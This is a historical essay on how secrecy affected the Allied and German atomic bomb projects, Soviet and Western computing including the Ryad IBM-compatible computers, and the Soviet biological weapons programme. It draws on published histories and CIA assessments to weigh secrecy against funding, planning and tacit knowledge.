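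In April 1939, the French group published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, German scientists had written to their government about uranium, and a British physicist had decided to alert his own. Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet scientists too. A single group outside the pact had defeated it, and publication had helped start the race that Szilard feared.

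The next attempt to withhold results went better. In 1940, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but eventually did so at a senior colleague's request. Louis Turner at Princeton also delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, a second material for bombs. That June, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, 18 months before the country entered the war.

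German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, treats the choice of heavy water as an immediate result of the American silence. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study suggests instead that German researchers thought graphite would be too expensive and slow to prepare. Weart says only that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the war. The silence probably helped to preserve the German mistake, but it also misled British and French scientists, who continued to favour heavy water because they too lacked the American result.

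### How Britain and America merged their bomb projects

In Britain, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were free to think about uranium because officials considered them too great a security risk to work on radar. In February 1940, they worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than most experts thought, if someone could separate the rare form called uranium-235. Britain's MAUD committee took up their idea but excluded both men because they were foreigners. In July 1941, the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and urged Britain to build one with American help.

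The committee sent its reports and minutes to Washington and heard nothing. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited in August, he found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had locked them in his safe without showing them to anyone. Oliphant then lobbied other scientists. In October, Vannevar Bush, the director of OSRD, took the British findings to President Roosevelt, who approved a full study and offered Britain close cooperation.

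Churchill's government hesitated because it believed it was ahead, feared leaks and did not want to depend on America for such a weapon. By July 1942, the American effort had grown so fast that Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, wanted to join it while Britain still had something to offer. "Soon we shall have little to none," he warned. But the Americans now thought they could solve the main problems alone and suspected Britain of wanting commercial advantages after the war, so from December they restricted what they shared.

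Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which set up a committee of American, British and Canadian representatives to oversee the exchange of information. The agreement let scientists work together on common research problems but limited the information Britain would receive about the large production plants. British scientists soon joined the Manhattan Project, and several went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint reactor laboratory in Montreal.

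Sharing research had its greatest effect before the formal merger. The MAUD report convinced American leaders that a bomb could be built during the war, when their own committee had been thinking mainly about power for submarines. In 1943, the Americans kept building their plants through the months when exchange had almost stopped. A partner's contribution can therefore be decisive early on, when one idea can redirect a project, and much smaller once the main task is to build factories.

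### Groves's compartments and the openness inside Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, insisted on strict compartmentalisation. About half a million people worked on the project during the war. Groves's other methods included codes, wiretaps, background checks and press censorship, according to a Los Angeles Review of Books review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

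Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to allow more discussion there. Scientists with full clearance could attend a weekly meeting on the whole problem. The laboratory was closed to outsiders but fairly open internally. This internal openness suited the work, because a change to the explosives could affect the metal, the timing and the physics at once.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described how a lack of information slowed one group at Los Alamos. Young soldiers were running calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer obtained permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and completed nine problems in three months. Feynman told the story many years later, and some of the improvement probably came from practice, but practice alone is unlikely to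 explain a ninefold increase in speed.

Szilard, who spent the war at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb. He thought the Americans had been slow to see that they could separate enough uranium-235 because the people who each knew part of the answer could not compare what they knew. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study supports part of this, concluding that excessive secrecy slowed the Allied project. It cites the locked safe, the exclusion of Frisch and Peierls and Churchill's reluctance to share. TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* adds that Briggs and Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the American committees, although Fermi and Szilard knew more about chain reactions than almost anyone.

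All these examples date from before Groves took over, so they provide little evidence about his own rules. About 20 months passed between the calculation by Frisch and Peierls and Bush's meeting with Roosevelt, but British scientists needed much of that time for experiments. Secrecy among committees may have delayed the work by several months. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the compartments that Groves imposed later.

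Historians have also become more sympathetic to Groves. According to *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995), a Library of Congress article, most earlier accounts portrayed him as a small-minded bureaucrat, a picture that the historian Stanley Goldberg disputed. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) stressed that the scientists' work was one of many critical components of the project. An engineer laying pipes in a uranium plant did not need to know how a bomb worked. Compartmentalisation probably did little harm in routine construction, but much more where people had to solve a new problem together.

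### Why Germany did not build a bomb

When the war began, Germany was the only country with an office devoted to the military uses of nuclear energy. By the winter of 1941–42, the German and American projects had spent nearly equal sums and reached similar results. The German army then judged that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time and kept the work in the laboratory, and Hitler dismissed it as "Jewish physics". But in December 1942, Roosevelt approved $400 million for production plants, and the American project eventually cost about $2 billion.

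In May 1942, the Americans decided to pursue five methods of making bomb material at once, so that the program could survive if some failed. Germany had no comparable alternatives when it suffered a series of setbacks that year, including an explosion that destroyed a reactor experiment in Leipzig. It never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Japan's effort was even smaller. Its army and navy worked separately, and the largest project had fewer than 15 full-time staff in early 1945.

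Secrecy cannot explain why the United States won the race to the bomb, because the losing projects were secret too. Money, industry and the support of political leaders explain far more. The withheld carbon result may have added to Germany's difficulties, but even with the right moderator Germany could not have built a bomb, because it would not pay for production plants.

The winners did not need to publish during the war, but they had started from public science. Physicists around the world had published more than a hundred papers on fission by the end of 1939, and the scientists who later built the bomb had trained at open universities. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a coalition can secretly turn published science into a weapon within about four years, but poor evidence that it could have made the original discoveries in secret.

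### How many years secrecy bought

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb works. Days later, Groves allowed publication of Henry DeWolf Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account that covered the science in much more detail than the engineering. Other countries then developed their own bombs at very different speeds.

| | First fission test | Years after the United States | First full hydrogen test | Years after the United States |
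|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

A full hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested a simpler single-stage design in 1953, and Britain's first attempts in mid-1957 were less powerful than intended.

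By 1945, spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Among them were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, a young American. The laboratory's internal openness let each of them learn far more than he could have if its work had been strictly compartmentalized. Meanwhile, Groves had agents watching Szilard. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves insisted in June 1943 that the surveillance continue "despite the barrenness of the results".

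The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies that espionage saved roughly two or three years. Even with the stolen design, Soviet engineers needed four years because they still had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants. Perfect secrecy might have extended the American lead to six or seven years. The secrecy America achieved delayed the Soviet bomb by less than that, mostly by hiding industrial methods that the spies had reported only in part.

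Secrecy worked better against Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, ended most exchange of nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. The British had to work out for themselves much of what they had helped develop, relying on what their scientists remembered from Los Alamos. The Quebec terms had already kept those scientists from learning much about the big plants. Congress allowed close cooperation again only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

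Britain tested a fission bomb three years after the Soviet Union, but it also started later and had less to spend, so the gap alone doesn't show that secrecy hurt a friend more than a rival. The Soviet government ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and the British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947. Counting from those decisions, the Soviet Union took 4 years and Britain took 5.7. The United States took 3.8 years from Roosevelt's meeting with Bush. China took 9.8 years from its decision in January 1955, with Soviet help at first but a much weaker industrial base.

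Starting dates also affect the comparison for the hydrogen bomb. China tested one 2.7 years after its first fission bomb, while the United States took 7.3 years. Much of the difference lay in how long each government waited before committing itself. President Truman did not order an intensive American programme until January 1950, and the full test followed 2.8 years later. The gap therefore does not by itself show that latecomers gained enormously from knowing a hydrogen bomb could work.

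## Soviet and Western computing

The wartime projects were too short to show whether secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. Computing is a better test because the Soviet Union and the West competed in it for about four decades. Western companies and universities published a great deal, and the United States released its wartime electronics research in 1946. The Soviet Union kept much of its computing secret, and from 1969 it ran its largest computer project jointly with its Eastern European allies. The Soviet Union fell years behind, but the two sides also differed in markets, factories and customers.

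### Early machines close to the Western level

In 1951, Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev completed the MESM, the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own program. As Goodman (1979) recounts in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Britain had run such a machine in 1949 and the United States in 1950. In 1953, the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

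Soviet engineers designed many of these machines themselves, as Malinovsky describes in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010). He had worked in the field but was not allowed to write about many of the projects until the early 1990s because they were military secrets.

The American lead widened quickly in the late 1950s. Both countries had first used computers for scientific calculation, but American companies then found that businesses would buy them to keep records. IBM and its rivals already sent salesmen to offices to sell typewriters and punched-card machines. The Soviet Union had no such industry. Its engineers favoured analogue computers, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and are good at solving equations but poor at handling text.

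The Soviet M-20, which went into production around 1958, used vacuum tubes, and a transistor version did not appear until late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thought the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them, so priorities explain part of the early lag.

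The best Soviet computer of the period was the BESM-6, which entered production in 1965. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. It was about as fast as the American CDC 3600 but much less powerful than the CDC 6600, which had appeared a year or two earlier. A slow memory and unreliable storage devices limited it further. Factories built just over 150 of them in 12 years.

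Soviet computer centres had to maintain their own machines and write most of their own programs. Their engineers altered the hardware to suit local needs, and eventually two centres with the same model often could not exchange programs. This incompatibility kept even unclassified knowledge from spreading.

### The decision to follow IBM

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Customers who outgrew a small model could buy a larger one without rewriting their programs. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union started producing its own family, the Ural-10 series, at almost the same time, but probably made fewer than 1,000.

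Accounts differ on when Soviet leaders decided to follow IBM. Holland (1974, *Soviet Cybernetics Review* 4, no. 3) reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision around 1964. The government issued a directive in December 1967. The official history begins in December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to develop the computers together. The computers were officially named the Unified System, or ES, but most people called them Ryad, the Russian word for "series".

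Some partners needed persuading. Poland wanted to continue a line of computers based on a British design, and Romania, which preferred French help, joined only in 1973. East Germany was already adapting the 360 and argued for it. The huge stock of existing IBM programs helped settle the matter. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that the wish to avoid risk had mattered even more.

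Levin, the project's deputy chief designer, recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the official in charge wanted to merge Moscow's computer institutes into one centre. The institutes refused because they were busy with their own machines and afraid of being dissolved. In 1970, the new centre had to send programmers to East Germany to use an IBM computer. It got its own System/360, a second-hand one, in 1971.

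When the partners finally displayed the Ryad computers in Moscow in May 1973, very little of the equipment worked. Repeated announcements that the machines were almost ready had already caused dissension among the East Europeans.

### What the copying involved

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic operations it can carry out and the code for each. Two machines with the same instruction set can run the same programs, even if their circuits differ. The Ryad designers adopted IBM's instruction set, its general architecture and its way of connecting processors to storage and printers. Goodman called this functional duplication. The designers did not try to reproduce every circuit, and he noted that nobody had ever copied a major computer system in that much detail.

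They still had to build hardware from Soviet and East European parts that would execute IBM's instructions. Most models used microprograms, which break each instruction into smaller steps and time those steps to suit the circuits. IBM's microprograms were practically useless on the Ryad circuits, which ran at different speeds. According to the 1980 CIA study, the designers of one early model may have tried to use them anyway, which may explain why the model failed at first.

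Next, Soviet and East European programmers adapted IBM's operating systems, the software that manages a computer's memory, storage and other programs. IBM supplied much of the documentation openly. Because the Soviet Union had bought some IBM machines legally, it could also take part in SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs and advice. Even so, the programmers took about as long to adapt the software as IBM had taken to write it. Young programmers found the work tedious. The commands stayed in English, so some operators needed a dictionary.

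CIA analysts concluded that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, had helped the Ryad teams more than studying the company's hardware. Once the teams had the documents, their main gap was tacit knowledge of how to assemble and test large programs.

Levin objected to the word "copying" because, in his view, the designers had adopted an international standard and done their own engineering. Western companies had made the same choice. The American company RCA was the first to build computers modeled on IBM's 360. Goodman judged Japanese companies the most successful at it, so following IBM did not by itself lead to failure.

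### Why following IBM built in a delay

The Soviet Ryad computers copied IBM designs, so developers could do little until IBM's machines were on sale. IBM began delivering the 360 around 1965 and its successor, the 370, around 1971. The first Ryad machines, based on the 360, went into production in 1972, already a generation out of date. Ryad-2, based on the 370, followed in the late 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the delay at seven to eight years for both generations.

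Suppose a follower delivers its copy of each machine *d* years after the original, and the leader's generations are *g* years apart. The follower's lag is *d* years when a copy arrives. The follower then stays at that level until the next copy arrives, so its lag grows to *d* + *g* years. If *d* is 7.5 and *g* is 6, the lag swings between 7.5 and 13.5 years. Improved models in between would reduce the swing, but the lag cannot fall below 7.5 years unless the follower copies faster or designs something of its own.

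The policy was also hard to reverse. In 1980, CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union would need about seven years to recover its investment in equipment, programs and training. If users had abandoned IBM's architecture, they would have lost the software they had just acquired. The analysts predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using general-purpose computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

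Soviet computing might not have done better if it had built on the BESM-6. Goodman described the American lead as overwhelming by the mid-1960s, before Ryad existed. Lebedev's old institute in Moscow also continued to design large computers, but the design of its Elbrus-1 resembled an American machine from 1970. The Elbrus-1 was supposed to combine up to ten processors, but one informant knew of only one with even two. The first commercial American supercomputer went on sale in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

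### The lag in 1985

For its 1985 assessment, the CIA compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Internal memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |

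Comparing the dates of first deliveries understates the lag of a country that makes a few good machines and then struggles to produce more. When the analysts took account of quantity, quality and price, their estimate of the Soviet lag in mainframes grew by about four years.

One account lists nine causes of the Soviet lag in computing but does not rank them. Central planning left factories short of components whenever a design changed. Managers had little reason to take risks and met production quotas at the expense of quality. Design institutes sometimes handed over products that factories then had to redesign. Soviet engineers were late to use computers in design and manufacturing, partly because they lacked good computers. Officials feared that computers could help opponents of the regime, so they restricted access. Ministries and institutes quarrelled, and customers received very poor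 support.

The remaining cause was compartmentalisation, which the analysts called "extraordinary", especially for technology with possible military uses. It slowed the flow of information, and teams unknowingly repeated one another's work.

Independent evidence shows that work was duplicated. By 1969, several groups in the Soviet bloc were separately adapting IBM designs. One ministry had already tried this for industrial computers before another took charge of Ryad. But the Moscow institutes that refused to merge knew the others existed and wanted to protect their own projects, much as the German navy had with its radar. Less secrecy would have prevented some of the duplication, but rival ministries would probably have continued to compete.

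### How knowledge moved in the West

Soviet engineers could read almost everything that Western engineers published. In the terms of the earlier worked example, *b* was potentially almost as large as *a*, so publication alone should have given the West little advantage. But Western companies also learned from each other in ways that were harder for Soviet engineers to follow.

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, announced the transistor in 1948. In 1952 it taught its manufacturing methods to companies that had each paid $25,000 towards a licence. A 1956 antitrust settlement then required AT&T to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. AT&T's disclosure was selective rather than fully open, and the paying companies received practical instruction that they could not have got from a patent. Goodman noted that the transistor's technical secrets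 spread quickly through the Western world.

People also carried knowledge when they changed jobs. In 1957, eight employees left the company of William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them later founded Intel, which produced the first microprocessor in 1971. Soviet engineers could not leave and start a company if their director rejected an idea.

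IBM guarded its manufacturing methods and moved more and more of its operating software into proprietary microcode, which was harder for outsiders to copy. But its customers needed to know how its machines behaved to write programs for them. This information also helped competitors build compatible machines, which customers could switch to without losing their software.

Around 1979, IBM was the main supplier for about two-thirds of general-purpose computer installations in the United States. It still faced about half a dozen large American rivals, and about as many more in Western Europe and Japan. It spent almost $1.4 billion a year on research and development, which Goodman saw as a sign of how seriously it took its competitors and its customers' complaints. IBM, the leading Western company, combined published interfaces with secret production methods. Customers and competitors exposed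 its mistakes, as they do with other private firms that innovate in secret.

### How much export controls explain

Western countries also worked together to withhold technology. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to control exports of strategic goods to communist countries. By the early 1980s it had 15 members, including Japan. Its restrictions could have caused part of the lag that believers in openness attribute to Soviet secrecy.

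The timing suggests that Western export controls were not the main cause of the Soviet lag in computing. In the 1950s and 1960s, when the gap first opened, the Soviet Union did not make full use of the Western technology it could get. Soviet restrictions on foreign travel kept specialists from the personal contact through which they might have learned most. Other political restrictions stopped imported knowledge from spreading inside the country.

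Soviet and East European agencies also evaded Western export controls. According to a CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), they had set up front companies in the West to buy chipmaking equipment and had acquired hundreds of items covering every stage of production. The CIA judged that the equipment, if combined, could have met all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the whole country's.

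Owning the right equipment did not guarantee production. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union legally bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory, along with extensive documentation. The Japanese company handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year it stopped making plated-wire memory itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor-quality Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

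Still, export controls probably did some harm to Soviet computing. In 1986, the CIA convened experts from business, universities and government, and it published their conclusions in *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987). They thought Soviet needs in microelectronics, software and systems engineering would be very hard to meet without active Western help, which export rules restricted. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of American policy, records the criticism that controls in the 1970s had focused too much on products and too little on know-how.

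Nobody has estimated how many years CoCom added to the lag. An estimate would require comparing embargoed products with similar ones the Soviet Union could buy freely. The Yerevan factory suggests that even the freely sold products would have shown a considerable lag. The same method would suit today's export controls on AI chips.

### Missing customers and small production runs

Soviet computer factories answered to planners, who judged them mainly by how many processors they made. Printers and storage devices came second, and installation and repairs counted for little. According to Goodman, replacing a faulty part could take a year in the Soviet Union, compared with hours or days in the United States. A research institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The machine kept overheating and worked three hours a day instead of the expected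 fifteen.

The computer's users had no other supplier and no effective way to make the factory improve. They could complain in the newspapers, and some did so bluntly. Publishing the design would not have helped, because these users, unlike the shut-out critics in Kantrowitz's argument, already knew exactly what was wrong but lacked the power to get it fixed.

Manufacturing was a separate weakness. Soviet engineers tried to copy a family of American circuits but had to change the design because of production problems. The large ES-1050 used circuits that ran very hot, and some ES-1050s reportedly stood idle for long periods after installation.

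Low demand made such problems harder to solve. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Large American manufacturers said they had learned to make chips well from high-volume production, which let them quickly see which steps caused the most rejects.

Most demand for Western chips was civilian. Experts at the 1986 CIA conference noted that defence accounted for about 7 per cent of the value of Western chip production. An industry that sold only to the military would have been about a fourteenth of the size, with correspondingly less production experience to learn from. The Soviet government could order more chips for missiles, but it was reluctant to create millions of independent computer users.

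### A coalition that still lagged

The Ryad coalition's core programme involved 70 to 80 research and production organisations and several hundred thousand people. If Bostrom is right that pooling helps most when developers work in secret, Ryad should have gained a good deal from it.

Pooling work on the Ryad computers brought the Soviet bloc some gains. Poland specialised in printers, Hungary in graphics devices and Bulgaria in disk drives. East German engineers built the model that followed IBM's design most closely, and it could run one of IBM's operating systems without changes. By 1979 several thousand Ryad computers were in use, far more than the Ural-10 series had achieved. But Ryad also had more political support and a proven design to follow, so pooling cannot explain all of the improvement.

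The partners had to compromise to cooperate. The project included the Czechoslovak model, which was only partly compatible with the others, to secure Czechoslovakia's participation. The Hungarian model came from a French design, which the French had based on an American one under licence. Levin admitted that the participating organisations had coordinated poorly and that the machines did not fit together as well as IBM's.

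Access to information was also unequal. Goodman reported that the Soviet Union could see almost anything it wanted in most of Eastern Europe but withheld much of its own work from its partners, including some of the work on Ryad. Such an arrangement lets the strongest member learn from its partners but gives those partners less to build on.

East Germany and Hungary may have been ahead of the Soviet Union in computing, relative to their size. Goodman thought their closer contact with Western specialists was one of the most important likely reasons. The comparison is useful because all three countries had central planning and belonged to the same coalition. It suggests that contact with outsiders helped, but the East Germans also had a reputation for fine engineering, and small countries are easier to supply with good equipment.

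The Soviet bloc pooled its computing work more formally than its Western rivals did, but still lost. Western companies mostly competed, although they also licensed inventions, read each other's papers and hired each other's staff. No committee assigned printers to one country and disk drives to another. Customers could leave a company that chose a bad design, whereas the Ryad partners were all committed to any design they agreed on.

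### Strong and weak fields under the same secrecy

American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Soviet military technology in 1983. The text is in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). The estimate allows a comparison within the Soviet Union, where the political system and general secrecy stay much the same.

| Field | Soviet position in 1983 |
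|---|---|
| Chemical warfare agents | Ahead of the United States |
| Some radar and sensors using millimetre waves | Ahead |
| Some research on lasers and other directed-energy weapons | Ahead |
| Microelectronics | 3–5 years behind |
| Military technology in general | About 5 years behind |
| Computing | 5–15 years behind |

The Soviet Union led in some of the fields it guarded most closely and did worst in computing, where it could read IBM's manuals. Secrecy alone therefore did not determine the pace of Soviet research, or the country would have lagged by a similar amount in every field.

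Money explains only part of the pattern. The agencies believed that Soviet spending on military research and development had been about double the American level in recent years. If so, the Soviet Union was using its resources badly, since it remained about five years behind overall. The analysts thought secrecy contributed to this by restricting the flow of information among Soviet researchers, but also helped the Soviet Union by giving the United States less time to respond to new weapons.

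Some of the Soviet leads may be weak evidence of how well the research was organised. The United States had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, so it was barely competing in that field. The agencies also admitted that they did not fully understand where the two sides stood. They were probably least certain where Soviet secrecy was strictest, and nervous analysts could have overrated a hidden programme.

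The experts at the 1986 CIA conference thought, more generally, that the Soviet system did relatively well when it could concentrate people and money on a defined target, as in some telecommunications and chip programmes, but badly when many technologies had to improve together. A computer needs chips, disks, software, repair services and users who report problems, and a weakness in any of them limits the rest. A laser weapon is also complicated, but one ministry can direct much of the work and the only customer is the military.

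Secrecy should do the most harm in technologies like computing, because many separate groups need to learn from one another. But central planning should also do the most harm there, and the Soviet Union had both. A secretive country with competitive computer companies, or an open one with central planning, would help separate the two explanations.

According to the National Intelligence Council, the Soviet Union moved computer technology into deployed military systems about six years faster than the United States. A technology that reached Soviet laboratories five years late could therefore enter service a year earlier than in America, while one that arrived fifteen years late would still be nine years behind. In 1985 the CIA thought that Soviet weapons apparently still lagged in their use of computers, so faster deployment made up for only part of the delay.

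The figures do not show the steadily growing damage Kantrowitz expected from long-lasting secrecy. The delay in mainframes was about the same for both generations of Ryad. In microelectronics, the agencies estimated that the lag had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 3–5 years in 1983. Soviet institutions were not becoming more open during those years, but they were acquiring a great deal of Western technology. These acquisitions could have hidden a decline in their own ability to innovate, so a shrinking lag is poor evidence that a secretive system is healthy.

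## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its rivals

Every state that developed biological weapons did so in secret, so there is no open programme to compare with the secret ones. Researchers can still compare secret programmes by how freely scientists within each could talk to one another. They can also compare Soviet military biology with Western civilian biology of the same period, which published most of its results.

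The United States began studying biological weapons in 1941, worked on them with Britain and Canada, and started offensive work at Fort Detrick in Maryland in the autumn of 1943. President Nixon ended the offensive work on 25 November 1969. In April 1972, the Soviet Union joined the United States and other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, an assessment of the main history of the Soviet programme, dates the Soviet violation of the treaty from 1975, the year it came into force. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the Soviet leaders' decision to expand their programme between 1969 and 1971, around the time Nixon ended the American offensive work.

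The United States gave up its biological weapons publicly, but the Soviet side did not believe it. Reporters watched the destruction of the American stocks. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but their agencies routinely exaggerated American threats, which helped the armed forces get money.

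According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), American intelligence operatives had spread false stories that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret, and these may have encouraged the Soviet expansion. If so, the operatives were undermining a disclosure that another part of the American government wanted the Soviet Union to believe.

### A weapons programme to rescue Soviet genetics

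Soviet biology was weak when the expansion began. In the 1930s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to persuade Stalin that his farming methods would double or triple harvests. The state then banned teaching Mendel's theory of inheritance and Darwin's theory of natural selection, and Lysenko kept his influence until 1964. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

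Secrecy did not cause this damage, since Lysenko's doctrine was public. Political power protected it from criticism, much as Kantrowitz thought such power protected cherished errors inside secret projects. Some geneticists survived by taking jobs under false pretences in institutes of physics and chemistry, whose directors opposed Lysenko. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, a closely guarded home of the Soviet bomb project, sheltered good science that the open universities could not teach, and a leading centre of molecular genetics began there.

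The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He apparently concluded that the leadership would pay for this only if it expected a weapon, so he warned that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for military purposes. Colleagues said he had remarked that offering ten drugs would win no support but offering one weapon would win plenty. The wording may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed said Ovchinnikov did most to win political backing. General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the army's biological work, argued for the weapons research within the General Staff. The existing programme dated from 1928 and had become so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, commanders had considered closing it.

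A top-secret decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation to run much of the new programme. Another decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

The knowledge behind both decrees came largely from Western journals. Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of micro-organisms in 1972, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* caught his attention even before American researchers published their first work on recombining DNA. Open science thus gave a secret weapons programme a large benefit, and the Soviet Union did not need spies to obtain it. But Western medicine and industry were the main users of the same papers, and the American government no longer had a biological weapons programme for the Soviet one to overtake.

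### How large the programme was

On paper, Biopreparat was a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. This cover story, known as a "legend", was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large industry of this kind. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, Biopreparat answered to the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which also coordinated its work with the army's institutes. The civilian and military systems shared some technology and staff.

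Estimates of the programme's staff vary by tens of thousands. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, give a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists puts peak employment at 25,000 to 32,000, with about 10,000 more in Defence Ministry laboratories. *Nuclear blindness*, a survey of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, suggests 15,000 for the ministry's facilities. Some of the difference probably comes from whom each author counted, since about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes.

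The cost is even less certain. *Nuclear blindness* estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, or roughly $2 billion at the official exchange rate. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) uses an estimate of $35 billion for the whole programme over about 60 years. The larger figure covers more organisations and more years, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Soviet planners set both the prices and the exchange rate, so no conversion into dollars is reliable.

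### Why skills did not travel

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes. She concluded that the main obstacle was learning to work with materials and equipment, which was harder than getting them. Living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings and handling, so much of the necessary skill is tacit.

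She divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. Experts could put the first kind into words, but only if a colleague notices what they are doing and asks about it. The second is too complex or too unconscious to explain, and a newcomer picks it up by working beside an expert for a long time. In a large project, much of the knowledge also belongs to the team as a whole, and no single member has all of it. A written report therefore leaves out much of what the next group needs.

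In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described Vector, an institute founded near Novosibirsk in the 1970s. Its first staff were excellent virologists who had never worked on weapons. They spent about five years learning how, even with specialists from an older institute to train them. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades, having started with nobody to learn from. The comparison suggests that experienced teachers save many years, but it is between one institute and a whole national programme that began 30 years earlier, when biologists knew much less.

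The Soviet system made this kind of teaching rare. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of the book, describes compartmentalisation so strict that researchers could rarely talk to other scientists, even in their own laboratories. The authorities avoided links between institutes so that nobody would know too much about the whole programme. They also built facilities very far apart. When a project moved to another site, the people who understood it often could not explain it to those who took it over.

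Posing as a drug company added to the organisation's problems, because it had to hide its real purpose from most of the scientists who might have helped it. After 1972 the Soviet Union also had to hide a breach of international law. Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons and that very few people in the General Staff knew about it.

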